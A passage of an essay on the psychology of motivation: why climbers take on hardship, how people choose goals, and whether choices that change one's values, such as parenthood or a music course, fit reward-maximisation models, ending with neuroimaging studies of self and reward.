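Climbers may also return because they misremember what the climb was like. Some wrote that their memory of a climb changed almost as soon as they reached the top. This fits the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending, and take little account of how long it lasted. Suppose a climber's experience is worth −4 on each of ten days, 9 on the summit day and 5 on a final day in the valley. The total is −26, but the average of the peak and the end is 7, so she will go again if she decides from memory.

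According to this explanation, climbers try to maximise pleasure but misjudge how much climbing gives them. However, Cole reports that even climbers who knew their memories were unreliable kept climbing, so a mistake about past pleasure probably doesn't fully explain why they climb.

### Four other motives

Loewenstein proposed four further motives: self-signalling, goal completion, mastery and meaning. Only some of them have much to do with identity.

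Self-signalling explains why a climber would choose hardship. She wants to impress herself and, as with private generosity, she values the act partly as evidence of her own character. Anyone can join a gym to feel like a healthy person and then stay at home, but a hard climb is practically impossible to fake. The misery is useful to her because an easy climb would be weak evidence.

Goal completion is the strong wish to finish what one has set out to do. Climbers with an extreme form of it, which they call summit fever, struggle to turn back at their planned time even though going on could kill them. Loewenstein suggests that people also use goals to resist their preference for immediate gratification. None of this requires a view of oneself, just as finishing a crossword doesn't. But a climber may push on because turning back would make her feel like a quitter, in which case she is self-signalling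 as well.

Mastery covers the pleasure of doing something well and of controlling one's surroundings. People tolerate pain better and feel less fear when they think they are in control. Climbers seem calm about dangers they believe they can influence, but are more afraid of those they believe they can't, such as falling rocks. Someone can enjoy using a skill without thinking about who she is, though she needs some idea of herself to be proud of that skill.

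Meaning comes closest to self-understanding. After nearly dying, climbers almost always wanted to give more time to the people close to them and less to their careers and possessions. According to Loewenstein, the experience made them aware of their mortality and stopped them putting things off. They may have learned what mattered to them, but that doesn't explain why they went, since few people climb in the hope of nearly dying. Wanting more time with family might even lead someone to stop climbing.

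### Whether satisfaction could pay for the climb

A hedonist, who thinks that people ultimately pursue pleasure, can reply that Loewenstein has left out the pleasures that matter to climbers. *Because it's there — and all that* (Reynolds, 1978) quotes the French politician Ramond de Carbonnières, who wrote as early as 1789 that the fatigues of the mountains "are not without their pleasures". Modern climbers speak of "type 2 fun", which is fun only in retrospect.

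Moollan objects in *What's the Value of Mountaineering?* that climbers often fail and still go back, and that success on the hardest climbs is too unlikely for anyone to attempt them for the pleasure of succeeding. The second objection is weak, because a 20 per cent chance of a satisfaction worth 100 is worth 20 on average, which outweighs a certain hardship of 10. The first is better, but only if the satisfaction depends on reaching the top.

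Climbers who keep going when turning back is plainly better would be stronger evidence against the hedonist. On Everest in 1996, two guided groups had agreed to turn round at 2 p.m. London Review of Books' *Into Thin Air* recounts that only three clients reached the summit before that deadline, and that many others kept climbing after it. Suppose a client values the summit at 100 and her life at 10,000, and that climbing after the deadline adds three percentage points to her risk of dying. By her own values, she gains at most 100 by going on and loses an expected 300.

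A hedonist could answer that the summit became more tempting as it got closer, as cake does to a dieter. The clients were also weak and short of oxygen, and their guides did not enforce the rule. So the Everest case suggests that people can abandon a judgement they made in safety, but it is little evidence of what they were pursuing instead.

The hedonist faces a more basic difficulty. Imagine a climber who stops on what she thinks is the summit, enjoys the view, and then learns that the true summit is twenty metres further on, in cloud. If she goes on, it isn't for a better view. She may well feel more satisfied at the true summit, but only because she wanted to get there. Her satisfaction depends on having the goal, so it cannot fully explain why she has the goal.

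The thrill of danger does not seem to be the main attraction either, although bergundsteigen's *How do mountaineers tick?* (2025) describes more than fifty years of research on climbers' attitudes to risk. According to the philosophical essay *A Plea for Risk*, mountaineers usually acknowledge the risks but think outsiders overestimate them. If climbers mainly wanted danger, they would have little reason to train for months to reduce it.

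### Becoming a climber in the face of death

A recent study suggests that some climbers enjoy reducing the danger more than facing it. The University of Mississippi's *Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (2025) describes how Christopher Newman, a marketing professor, joined 21 other climbers on a five-day guided climb of Mount Rainier in Washington State. He observed and talked to the group on the way up. About a quarter did not reach the summit. Several months later, he and three colleagues interviewed eight of the climbers in depth. According to Kopp's *Why Do Consumers Risk Their Lives to Climb Mountains?* (2025), the team also used netnography, the study of online communities.

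The climbers took most satisfaction in preparing, working as a team and managing risk well. Some came to define success as surviving and acting on their values, whether or not they reached the top. This helps the hedonist with the problem of failure, because a climber who turns back can still be satisfied with how she prepared and behaved. But her satisfaction then depends on her values.

Newman and his colleagues interpret this through terror management theory, which holds that people respond to the fear of death by investing in things that relieve it. Arendsen, Brugman and colleagues (2025) call these things "anxiety buffers" in *Terror Management Theory in the Consumer Domain*. Newman argues that people in danger hold more tightly to the values of others who face the same danger, and that disciplined climbing then calms them by raising their self-esteem and making them feel more like "climbers".

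One could write this as a reward for reducing anxiety, much like the reward for reducing thirst. But most of the anxiety comes from the mountain, and she could avoid it by staying at home. The theory explains why she goes only if being a climber reduces her fear of death in ordinary life more than the climb increases it, and interviews about one climb cannot show whether it does.

The study also covered only eight people on one guided climb, who may not resemble mountaineers in general. The researcher leading it had shared the experience he was asking about, and the climbers had months in which their memories of it could become more positive. There was no comparison group that had done something hard but safe, such as a long trek, so it is difficult to tell whether danger contributed anything beyond effort and company. The interviews are good evidence that some climbers describe their satisfaction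 in terms of identity, but weaker evidence that identity motivated them to climb.

### Effort that has been paired with reward

A simpler reconstruction starts from the effort itself. People and other animals usually avoid effort when an easier option offers the same reward. But *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) collects many cases in which they value effort, including mountaineers who value climbing because it is hard.

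The psychologist Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness offers a mechanism. In everyday life, hard work tends to bring larger rewards than easy work. When reward regularly follows the feeling of exertion, that feeling comes to signal reward and becomes mildly rewarding itself, or at least less unpleasant. This carries over to new tasks. Rats rewarded for pressing a lever with great force later persisted longer at an unrelated runway task than rats rewarded for light presses. Students and children rewarded for hard tasks also persisted longer on different ones.

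These studies left open whether people had learned to value effort or success. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, therefore paid people for effort directly. In their first experiment, 121 people did memory tasks of varying difficulty while the researchers measured effort from heart activity. One group earned more when they tried harder, while the other received random payments. Both groups then chose maths problems, knowing they could earn no more money. The group paid for effort chose harder problems.

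Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues used a similar procedure in *The pleasure of effort* (2025) to test whether people enjoy the effort. They measured effort by the short delay between the heart's electrical signal and the ejection of blood, which shrinks as a person tries harder. They paid one cent for every 0.2 milliseconds it shortened. The 194 participants then did unpaid sums while electrodes recorded the muscles they used to smile and frown.

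The smiling muscle was more active in the group that had been paid for effort, but only after they finished a problem, and most clearly after hard ones. This is rather like type 2 fun. The two groups gave similar ratings of how much they wanted to do the sums and how much they liked them, so the evidence for pleasure comes mainly from the muscle activity.

The smiles might have reflected relief that a hard problem was over. Kraus and colleagues argue against this because, in the group that had been paid for effort, stronger smiling after hard problems went with higher ratings of liking. They expected relief to produce the opposite pattern. But participants rated each problem after finishing it, and relief might have raised their ratings, so the result does not entirely rule out relief.

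People who choose hard tasks may also find them less hard than others do. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most participants strongly preferred the easier of two tasks. Some occasionally chose the harder one, especially for more money, and how much the harder task slowed people down helped predict who chose it. Mountaineers may climb partly because their bodies cope well with it.

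Learned industriousness needs only a simple reward signal, which a brain could compute from the feeling of exertion and the rewards that tend to follow. It also usefully predicts that people who have been rewarded for effort in one activity will choose more of it in another. But it explains too little about mountaineering. If a climber enjoyed only the exertion, she could get it just as well, and more safely, from a rowing machine in a warm room. Perhaps summits and admiration have rewarded her specifically for effort on mountains. In that case she should gradually lose interest if both stop, much as a dog gradually stops responding to a bell that no longer brings food.

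### Pride in what one controls

A climber's satisfaction may depend on believing that she got herself up the mountain. *The Pursuit of Pride* describes experiments on this belief, in which participants tried to pick the brightest of several squares. Some squares were so similar that participants could almost never tell whether they were right, so the researchers could let them win half the time, whatever they chose, without most of them noticing. In a comparison task, people won equally often but the result appeared to depend on chance.

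Participants felt better about winning, and prouder in particular, when they believed their own actions had caused it. This belief also changed activity in brain regions that respond to information about the self, and how strongly that activity correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which is involved in processing reward. Participants' pride and sense of control were related to how much they valued the task in which they seemed to have control. The researchers had fixed the results, so participants were responding to a belief that they had control rather than to actual control.

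A simple version of this reward is

felt reward = outcome × (1 + *c* × share the person attributes to herself)

where *c* is the extra weight on outcomes she thinks she caused. Let a win be worth 10, a loss −10, and *c* be 0.5. If she attributes 80 per cent of the result to herself, a win feels like 14 and a loss like −14. With equal chances of each, the average is 0, the same as in a game of pure luck. Pride alone therefore gives her no reason to prefer the task she seems to control.

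She will prefer control if she takes more credit for wins than blame for losses. If she attributes 80 per cent of a win to herself but only 30 per cent of a loss, a loss feels like −11.5 and the average rises to 1.25. A climber who credits her skill for a summit and blames the weather for a failure can gain overall even if she often fails. She would also prefer control if she expected practice to improve her chances, and neither reason requires her to enjoy danger.

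The reward function now has to include the self, but only as the cause of an outcome. Someone can be proud of throwing a good dart without drawing any conclusion about her character. A brain could easily compute such a reward, since people routinely judge whether they caused something, though not always correctly. If this account is right, climbers choosing between two equally dangerous routes should prefer the one where survival depends on skill to the one where it depends on falling rocks. If they wanted only thrills, they should have no preference.

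### Goals that supply their own reward

Both reconstructions so far assume that something was rewarding before the climber chose her mountain. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) considers how people might choose what to find rewarding. In its model, a person picks a goal, and the goal determines the reward function. The reward is 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else, so a climber who has chosen a summit gets no reward until she reaches it.

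She still needs a way to choose among goals. If she always chose the one with the highest expected reward, she would keep climbing the nearest easy hill. Gershman therefore proposes that people choose goals by their expected prediction error, which is the total amount by which things are likely to turn out better than expected along the way, with later surprises counting for less.

Each error equals the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate of the next situation's value, minus the estimate for the present one. When the errors are added up, the estimate for every later situation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these estimates cancel. What remains is

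expected prediction error = true value of pursuing the goal − current estimate of that value

Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value for each day the climber waits. She can reach a familiar hill in a day, so its value is 0.9, and she estimates it correctly. A harder mountain takes three days and is worth 0.9³, or 0.73, but she doubts herself and estimates 0.3. A third peak is beyond her and worth 0, though she estimates 0.1. The expected prediction errors are 0 for the hill, 0.43 for the mountain and −0.1 for the third peak, so she chooses the mountain. Once she has climbed it often enough to know that she can, her estimate rises to 0.73 and the mountain no longer attracts her.

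People do sometimes return to things they know they enjoy, so Gershman adds a weight, *α*, on ordinary value:

score for a goal = true value − (1 − *α*) × current estimate

With *α* at 0.3, the mountain scores 0.52 and the hill 0.27, but with *α* at 0.8, the hill scores higher, at 0.72 to the mountain's 0.67. The same model can therefore describe both someone who seeks out new challenges and someone who is content with a favourite walk.

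The rule also addresses the worry that people who choose their own rewards could decide to find everything rewarding. Someone who did so would come to expect a reward everywhere, so nothing would be better than expected. Gershman adds that a good rule should lead people to a wide range of achievable goals without going round in circles, reuse calculations the brain already makes, and not depend heavily on how one describes the situation.

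### Why a chosen goal can be hard to drop

As with the couple's holidays, one could recover a single fixed reward function by counting the current goal as part of the situation, and Gershman accepts this. The advantage of choosing a goal first is practical. It leaves a person with much less to think about while she pursues the goal, but she may persist with a bad one.

That looks a lot like summit fever. If only the summit yields a reward, turning back and dying on the way both yield 0, so even a small chance of reaching the top is better than either. A climber will turn round only if she reconsiders the goal, or if her reward function includes other things, such as staying alive. Most climbers do turn round sometimes, so the basic model is too simple, but it shows why a fixed turn-around time is useful. The set time forces a climber to reconsider the goal when she might otherwise think only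 about how to reach it.

Gershman uses experiments with children aged four and five to show that people pursue even odd goals efficiently. When asked to fetch a pencil from a wall, most children took one within easy reach, but when asked to play a game to get one, they tended to choose a pencil they had to jump for. Gershman also cites Bruce Masters, who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs, as an example of how doggedly adults pursue arbitrary goals. It is less clear that expected prediction error kept Masters going, because the later pubs probably surprised him very little.

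Some independent evidence supports the idea that people value positive surprises. In a gambling study, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were, and in other experiments people preferred tasks on which they were improving. Gershman also applies the model to people who avoid testing for Huntington's disease, since their optimism makes a negative prediction error likely.

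The model does not easily explain how the climber knows that she will be pleasantly surprised. If she can tell that the mountain is worth 0.73, she should already have raised her estimate from 0.3. Gershman assumes that the estimate stays fixed or changes slowly while she chooses, but she still needs some other way to anticipate the error, such as remembering that she surprised herself on similar mountains. Golman and Loewenstein (2012), in *Expectations and Aspirations*, use separate reference points for what people expect and what they aspire to.

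A brain could probably calculate a prediction error once it occurs, since dopamine neurons appear to signal such errors, but nobody has shown that dopamine causes people to choose one goal over another. Gershman also says that new experiments are needed to test whether the theory can predict people's goals quantitatively. Until then, people's tendency to choose moderately hard goals and move on after reaching them does not clearly support the theory over other theories of learning and improvement.

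The model includes only a limited part of the climber's view of herself: the estimate of 0.3 reflects what she thinks she can do, but not what sort of person she thinks she is. Trying to set a record for visiting pubs could have the same expected prediction error as climbing a mountain, so the model cannot explain why she would rather be a mountaineer than a man like Masters. "Being a mountaineer" could be made the goal, but then most of the explanation would come from her idea of what a mountaineer is.

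### Changing the summit

A guided expedition could help separate these explanations. If bad weather forces the guides to switch to a lower summit that is just as hard to climb and requires as much skill, climbers who value effort, pride or evidence of their own toughness should be nearly as satisfied as before. Those who mainly wanted to complete their goal should be disappointed, at least until they adopt the new summit as their own.

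Now suppose they reach the original summit, but the guides do most of the work and pull them up the difficult parts. A climber who wanted only to achieve the goal should be content, but one who wanted effort, pride or evidence of toughness should feel cheated.

Pride is harder to separate from self-signalling, because the same climb can provide both. As with the lawyer who is sure that she loves the law, the best evidence would come from veterans who are already certain of their toughness. If they climb mainly for self-signalling, they should be the first to accept an easier route, but not if they climb for pride.

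## Choosing to become a different person

A climber who picks a different summit changes her goal for a week. People can also make choices that change what they care about for the rest of their lives, such as having a child, emigrating or joining a religious order. A reward maximiser compares its options using a fixed reward function, but these choices change that function.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. As a parent he would have less time for his friends, which he expected to dislike. But he had watched friends become parents and start to value time with their child more than time with their friends. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which values a person should use to make a choice that could change their values. One of his examples is Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. Writing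 it would raise her literary standards, so the finished book would meet her current standards but not her new ones, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, she would keep her current standards and wish she had.

### Vampires and parents

In *The Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and family have all become vampires and recommend it enthusiastically, but they say no human can understand what it is like. In a post for Oxford University Press, Paul calls an experience transformative if people have to go through it to know what it will be like for them, and if it also changes their core preferences.

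Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* starts from the ordinary idea that people should decide whether to become parents by imagining what it would be like. To choose rationally in this way, a woman would have to compare the value of her own experience of parenthood with the value of staying childless. But Paul thinks she can learn what having a first child is like only by having one, and by then she may care about different things. Paul concludes that a choice based on such imaginings is not rational, whichever way it goes. The argument does not apply to someone who has a child for another reason, such as duty to her family. Agnes Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, reports that Paul also draws the harsher conclusion that a woman who wants a child and cannot have one is irrational to grieve.

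In reward learning, an agent that doesn't know how rewarding an option is finds out by trying it. A customer who overestimates a new café lowers her estimate after a visit and goes elsewhere. But people can't try parenthood and then return to where they started, and the parent who judges the result has a different reward function from the person who chose to have a child.

Paul's critics mostly dispute her claim about ignorance. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) points out that many people have looked after younger siblings, nieces and nephews, that parents choose again when they consider a second child, and that people are alike enough to learn from each other. In Crooked Timber's *What you can't expect when you're expecting* (2013), Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy reject learning from other parents, because you cannot tell which parents you resemble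 before having a child. They also reject playing it safe by choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. If the worst outcome is a child one bitterly regrets having, everyone should remain childless under this rule, even someone who believes she would love a baby.

The critics have the stronger argument. A patient does not know how she will respond to a drug, but it still helps her to learn that most patients improve. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* quotes and disputes Paul's claim that the usual story about family planning is little more than "pleasant fiction". A maximiser needs only an average over the possibilities, and other parents can supply a rough one. A childless woman can learn from their reports how satisfied she is likely to be by a parent's standards, but she still has to decide whether to use those standards.

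### Choosing in order to find out

At the end of her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul proposes a solution. People can have a child because they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they will become, without predicting that they will enjoy it. On this proposal, they prefer to acquire new preferences, whatever those turn out to be.

One could write this as a reward for curiosity about one's own future reward function. However, Callard objects that curiosity is a "paradoxically promiscuous" reason, because it favours emigrating as much as having a child. A couple who want a baby would not be equally content with moving to Peru. Paul could reply that the couple are curious about parenthood in particular. That is more realistic, but then something other than curiosity has made them want to find out about parenthood rather than emigration.

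### A course and a pill

Even someone who knew exactly how a choice would change her would have to decide which standard to judge it by. Suppose a woman values an evening of pop music at 8 and an evening of classical music at 2. A course in music appreciation would raise the value of classical music to 9. Suppose also that a pill would make counting blades of grass, which she now finds worthless, worth 10.

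| Evening spent on | Value to her now | Value to her later |
|---|---|---|
| Pop | 8 | 8, if she changes nothing |
| Classical music | 2 | 9, after the course |
| Counting blades of grass | 0 | 10, after the pill |

She has a hundred free evenings, which are worth 800 in total if she changes nothing. If she takes the course, she spends ten evenings on it at 2 each and has ninety left at 9 each, for a total of 830. She will therefore actually receive more reward if she takes it. But taking it is a serious mistake by her present values, which put a hundred evenings of classical music at only 200.

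The pill works at once, so it brings her 1,000 in later reward but is worth nothing by her present values. She takes the pill if she maximises later reward and stays with pop if she goes by her present values. Neither calculation ranks the course highest, yet she may well want the course and refuse the pill.

She might refuse because people who count grass probably have few friends, or because she doesn't trust the pill. We are meant to assume that the 10 already accounts for loneliness and side effects, but studies of the experience machine showed that people find such assumptions hard to accept. Nobody has been offered this pill, so it is only a plausible guess that people would refuse it.

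### Learning to care about music

When the woman signs up for the course, she might be doing what Callard calls aspiration, the work of coming to value something new. Callard follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in holding that valuing something involves more than enjoying it. Someone who values opera believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees reasons to act on its behalf, and thinks these responses are justified.

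Callard contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. She gave up vegetarianism after visiting her extended family in Hungary, because refusing their food conflicted with her idea of a good guest, and she even tried to enjoy the meat. Hospitality mattered to her before and after the change, so she knew exactly what she would gain. Bill, by contrast, takes a music class and buys a subscription to the symphony, although music serves none of his other projects and uses up time and money they need. If he said he was doing it for the intrinsic value of music, he would sound unconvincing, because he does not yet appreciate that value.

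*Proleptic Reasons* (2016) introduces Callard's term for the kind of reason Bill has. A proleptic reason anticipates a fuller reason that the person does not yet grasp. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard says that such a reason has two sides. The near side, such as a good grade, appeals to the person as she is, and the far side belongs to the person she is trying to become. A true aspirant is embarrassed that grades matter to her.

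Callard also tells Marshall that aspirants aim to acquire a desire, not to satisfy one. Taking the pill could fit that description, since it would give the woman a powerful new desire. Callard's account excludes it because aspiration is a form of learning, and the pill would teach the woman nothing about grass. Callard adds that nobody can aspire to bad values, since "you cannot learn what is not the case".

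So the woman could be objecting to taking a pill or to becoming someone who loves counting grass. It would help to offer her two more options, a pill that makes classical music worth 9 overnight and a demanding course that makes counting grass worth 10. If she accepts the music pill and refuses the grass course, she cares mainly about what she ends up valuing. If she refuses both pills but would consider either course, she cares about changing through her own efforts. A reward account would need a different addition in each case.

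### Whether this takes a special kind of reason

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that it does. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He set out to enjoy the running itself and eventually did. At first he had just enough reason to run. As running became easier and he noticed more to enjoy in it, he had more reasons. Each run made sense by ordinary standards.

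This fits a reward theory well, because the woman never has to act on a value she cannot yet feel. Suppose a friend comes to the concerts and the friend's company is worth 7 to her. An evening of classical music is then worth 2 + 7 = 9, which is more than an evening of pop alone. If the value of the music itself gradually rises to 9, the woman will later go without the friend.

The friend's company explains why she goes to concerts, but not why she would be disappointed if the music stayed at 2. Katsafanas describes two music students, Brad and Jane. Both want good grades, but Jane would reject a method that gave her the grade without helping her appreciate music. He thinks an ordinary reason can explain this too. Jane may see that people she respects value music and want to understand why. That would also explain why someone would refuse the pill, since nobody they respect counts grass.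 Katsafanas notes that Callard's aspirants always have models to follow and never aspire to value something nobody else values.

In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson (2024) objects that Callard's music student hardly seems to want music. She respects it intellectually but takes no pleasure in it, which leaves unexplained how she got started. Wolfson thinks aspirants already partly grasp what they are pursuing, like the lover of wisdom in Plato's *Symposium*, who is neither wise nor wholly ignorant. An evening worth 2 on average might contain five minutes that the woman found astonishing. She would then know something of what she was pursuing, whereas she has had no such experience with grass. But the maker of the pill could offer her a trial. If she loved the trial and still refused the pill, a partial grasp would not explain the difference between the two cases.

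Callard anticipates the objection that a weak appreciation of music is enough to explain the student's progress. She replies that aspirants stand on their early appreciation as one stands in "the spongy mud of a swamp". As evidence, she argues that university students are neither customers who already know what they want nor children whom teachers mould. This leaves out many of the reasons students go to university, including jobs and friends, but it does fit the familiar case of a student who chooses a subject because she suspects there is more to it than she can see.

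### Whether she valued it all along

Someone defending reward maximisation could deny that the woman's standard changes. Pettigrew discusses a theory of this kind, and notes that in 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker assumed stable tastes to explain things like addiction and the effects of advertising. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays has valued pleasant tastes all week, and only the source of the pleasure has changed. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and did not want to learn to like it, because then he would end up eating it. This is funny because he would enjoy the broccoli by then.

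If the woman has always wanted enjoyment, taking the course is like learning to like broccoli, but so is taking the pill. Pettigrew's own objection is that this theory makes it too easy to change one's values, since people should accept any change that brings more of what they will then want. One could say instead that she has always wanted *musical* enjoyment, which would exclude grass. But it would also exclude taking up painting, so the theory would need a new constant for each new interest.

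According to a different theory, her opinion of what is truly valuable changes, as when new parents say that their baby taught them the importance of family. This distinguishes the course from the pill, because lessons can give her evidence about the worth of music, whereas the pill only makes her believe that grass is valuable. But the theory is hard to reconcile with the numbers. If she is certain that she will come to rate classical music at 9, and trusts that judgement, she should rate it at 9 already. The 2 can then measure only how much she enjoys it now.

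She might instead be unsure how much classical music is worth to her. If she thinks there is a 1 in 8 chance that it is worth 9 and a 7 in 8 chance that it is worth 1, the average is 2. She will find out which by taking the course. If it is worth 9, she gains 1 on each later evening, and if it is worth 1, she goes back to pop, so the expected gain is only an eighth of a point per evening. She gives up 6 on each of the ten evenings of lessons, or 60 in all, and would need another 480 evenings to recover that. People might take such a course out of hope, but it is a poor way to maximise reward.

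Pettigrew rejects this theory because it assumes that there is one objectively correct set of values. A reward theorist could perhaps assume only that the brain treats some changes of mind as learning and others as interference. It is unclear how the brain would tell them apart, since music lessons also work partly through repetition and the company of people who already love music.

### A reward for having the right rewards

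Another reply adds a higher-order reward, which depends on the kind of reward function a person has. Pettigrew, for example, enjoys reality television but would rather enjoy Handel. He considers a theory that multiplies the value of each possible life by how much the person now wants to have the tastes that go with it. If the woman gives a weight of 1 to being a lover of classical music, 0.8 to staying as she is and 0 to being a counter of grass, the course scores 9, pop scores 6.4 and the pill scores 0.

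This gives the right order, but Pettigrew finds two faults in it. Her higher-order preferences may change along with her other preferences, so after taking the pill she might be delighted to be someone who counts grass. He also sees no reason why the higher-order preference should take priority. Someone who watches reality television and wishes he liked Handel could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

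Pettigrew asks how people ought to choose. The second fault he identifies matters less for explaining how they do choose, because people may be built to give such wishes priority. The weights are a bigger problem. Setting them to 1 and 0 assumes that she would like to be one sort of person and not the other, which is what the reward was supposed to explain.

### Letting every self have a say

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves who disagree. In *Choosing for changing selves*, he describes himself as "a corporate entity" and recommends choosing by a weighted average of the selves' values.

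The weighted average does not easily produce the woman's choice. Let *w* be the weight on her present self and 1 − *w* the weight on the self who will live with the result:

- pop: 8
- the course: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*
- the pill: 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 10*w*

The course beats pop only if *w* is less than 1/7, and beats the pill only if *w* is more than 1/3, so no single weight makes the course better than both. Past selves who shared her present tastes would only add to *w*.

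The group could give some future selves more weight than others. Pettigrew mentions weighting them by their similarity to the present self. If the future music lover has a weight of 0.9 and the future grass counter 0.5, the course scores 8.3 and the pill scores 5. This works if the music lover is more like her. But the pill might change nothing else about her, while a love of classical music could bring new friends and new opinions. She can count the music lover as more similar only if she judges similarity by what matters to her about herself.

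The sums also assume that her 8 now and her 9 later are on the same scale. One method that Pettigrew discusses, the zero-one rule, scores each self's best option as 1 and its worst as 0. Pop now, classical music after the course and grass after the pill would then all count as 1 to the self who enjoys them, so later reward would give her no reason to change.

Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, consider simpler rules, such as obeying one's present self, one's first self or the majority of one's selves, and find them arbitrary. A majority vote is worthless in the case of the pill, because by taking the pill the woman creates the selves who would vote. Mitrouchev and Buonomo also observe that one person makes most sense of life at 24 and another at 67, so economists who might prefer to consult her most mature self could not identify it by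 age alone.

### Drifting, and explaining it afterwards

Perhaps nobody makes these choices the way the theories describe. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that there is no rational way to make a decision that changes your core preferences, because the person you are before it and the person you become have different grounds for choosing. A woman could accept spare concert tickets from a neighbour, grow used to the music, and say years later that she had always wanted to be a music lover. If habits can form through repetition, as Collins's experiments suggest, she would not have needed to enjoy the early concerts.

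Her later satisfaction would not show that she had aimed at the change. Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values, just as the grass counter would certainly approve of her pill.

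When people change gradually, it is harder to tell whether they are drifting. According to Thomason's review of *Aspiration*, Callard denies that people become parents all at once. They daydream about it and look after other people's children, and the decision to go ahead is only one step in the process. This is a good reply to Paul, whose example of becoming a vampire leaves no chance to practise. But someone could take all these steps and become a parent without ever aiming to change.

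People's behaviour before the new value takes hold is better evidence. Suppose the neighbour stops offering tickets while the woman still finds most concerts dull. She should stop going if she was drifting, but an aspirant would start buying her own tickets. Callard spent her early twenties trying to become a classicist. She worked through thousands of pages of translation and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. People do not usually put in that much effort by drifting. Callard tells the story in retrospect, but she did not stay a classicist, so she has less reason to make the attempt sound wise.

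### What would have to be in the reward

A reward function that counted only the enjoyment of each evening would rank the pill first, because the pill provides the most. To rank the course above pop and pop above the pill, the function must include something else, which could be whether a change came from learning or what sort of person the woman wants to be. Rewarding learning requires a standard for telling learning from interference. If the function instead rewards being a certain sort of person, it contains her ideal of herself, and most of the explanation comes from that ideal.

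A brain could not add up the enjoyment of a hundred evenings it cannot yet imagine, which is the part of Paul's argument that her critics have not refuted. But it could use a cruder method, as in Pettigrew's example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything and would like to value frivolity slightly more. His friend Gail seems to have the balance right, so he considers spending more time with her in the hope that his preferences will move towards hers. He only needs to notice that he admires Gail and is unlike her, without knowing how much he would enjoy being frivolous.

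If this kind of imitation explains why Giang wants to become like Gail, he should lose interest on learning that her light-heartedness is an act and that she privately finds it a strain, even if he still expects that he would enjoy being light-hearted himself. A reward for later enjoyment does not predict this loss of interest.

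## Whether the brain treats the self as a kind of reward

Most of the reward functions considered so far have needed a term for what a person thinks of herself, such as that she is generous, tough or a lover of music. A defender of reward maximisation can accept this and reply that the brain treats being a certain kind of person as one more reward, like juice or money. If so, the brain should use at least some of the same mechanisms to respond to the self and to other rewards.

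Most researchers who have studied how the brain processes self and reward used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to estimate roughly which parts of the brain are working harder. *Is our self nothing but reward?* (2011), a review of this research, discusses three models. In the integration model, the brain processes self and reward in nearly the same way. In the segregation model, the two are almost unrelated. In the parallel processing model, the brain processes the self alongside simpler rewards, so the two could influence each other without being the same.

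### Winning money and recognising what matters

In *Is our self based on reward?*, de Greck, Rotte and colleagues (2008) compared the brain's response to reward with its response to things people judged closely related to themselves. Both responses appeared in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, which belong to the dopamine system, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. The two responses did not differ early on, but the later part was stronger for self-related things.

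Blood oxygen takes several seconds to respond to neural activity, so two responses that look alike early on could still come from different events in the neurons. De Greck and colleagues also looked for a response to the self only in regions that had already responded to reward, so they could not have found a region that responds to the self alone.

*Is Our Self Nothing but Reward?* (Enzi, de Greck and colleagues, 2009) removed that restriction. The researchers scanned 19 healthy adults who did three tasks with pictures of food, alcohol and gambling. In the reward task, participants placed bets and saw whether they had won or lost money, although the researchers had fixed the results. In the relevance task, they rated each picture's personal relevance as high or low. In the control task, they said whether the picture was horizontal or vertical.

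Some regions responded more to wins than to losses and also more to high than to low relevance. These included the caudate nucleus on both sides, the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. In the anterior insula, which helps connect emotion with awareness of the body, the response differed between high and low relevance but not between wins and losses.

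Neither finding is very secure. The overlap appeared only at a lenient statistical threshold that didn't correct for the many places the researchers had searched. A separate check of the anterior cingulate supported it, but only narrowly for personal relevance (*p* = .045). In the left insula, the response to relevance was significant (test statistic 2.48) and the response to winning was not (1.47). Those figures are fairly close, and a difference in significance doesn't show that the insula responds more to relevance than to winning. In the right insula, even the response to relevance was only a trend.

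The pictures also make the overlap hard to interpret. Someone who judges a picture of wine to be highly relevant to her probably likes wine, so her brain may be responding to something she enjoys rather than to anything about who she is.

Later studies found activity in similar regions. According to *Neural correlates of integrated self and social processing*, activity in the ventral part of the medial prefrontal cortex and in the midbrain around the ventral tegmental area rose with people's ratings of how closely things related to themselves. *Self-allocation bias in performance-based cooperative decisions is driven by self-interest* (2026) reports that the medial prefrontal cortex and right anterior insula were more active when people made allocation decisions about themselves. The insula result agrees with Enzi and colleagues, but decisions about oneself usually also affect what one gets,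 so it is hard to tell whether the activity relates to the self or to reward.

### Mattering and being rewarding

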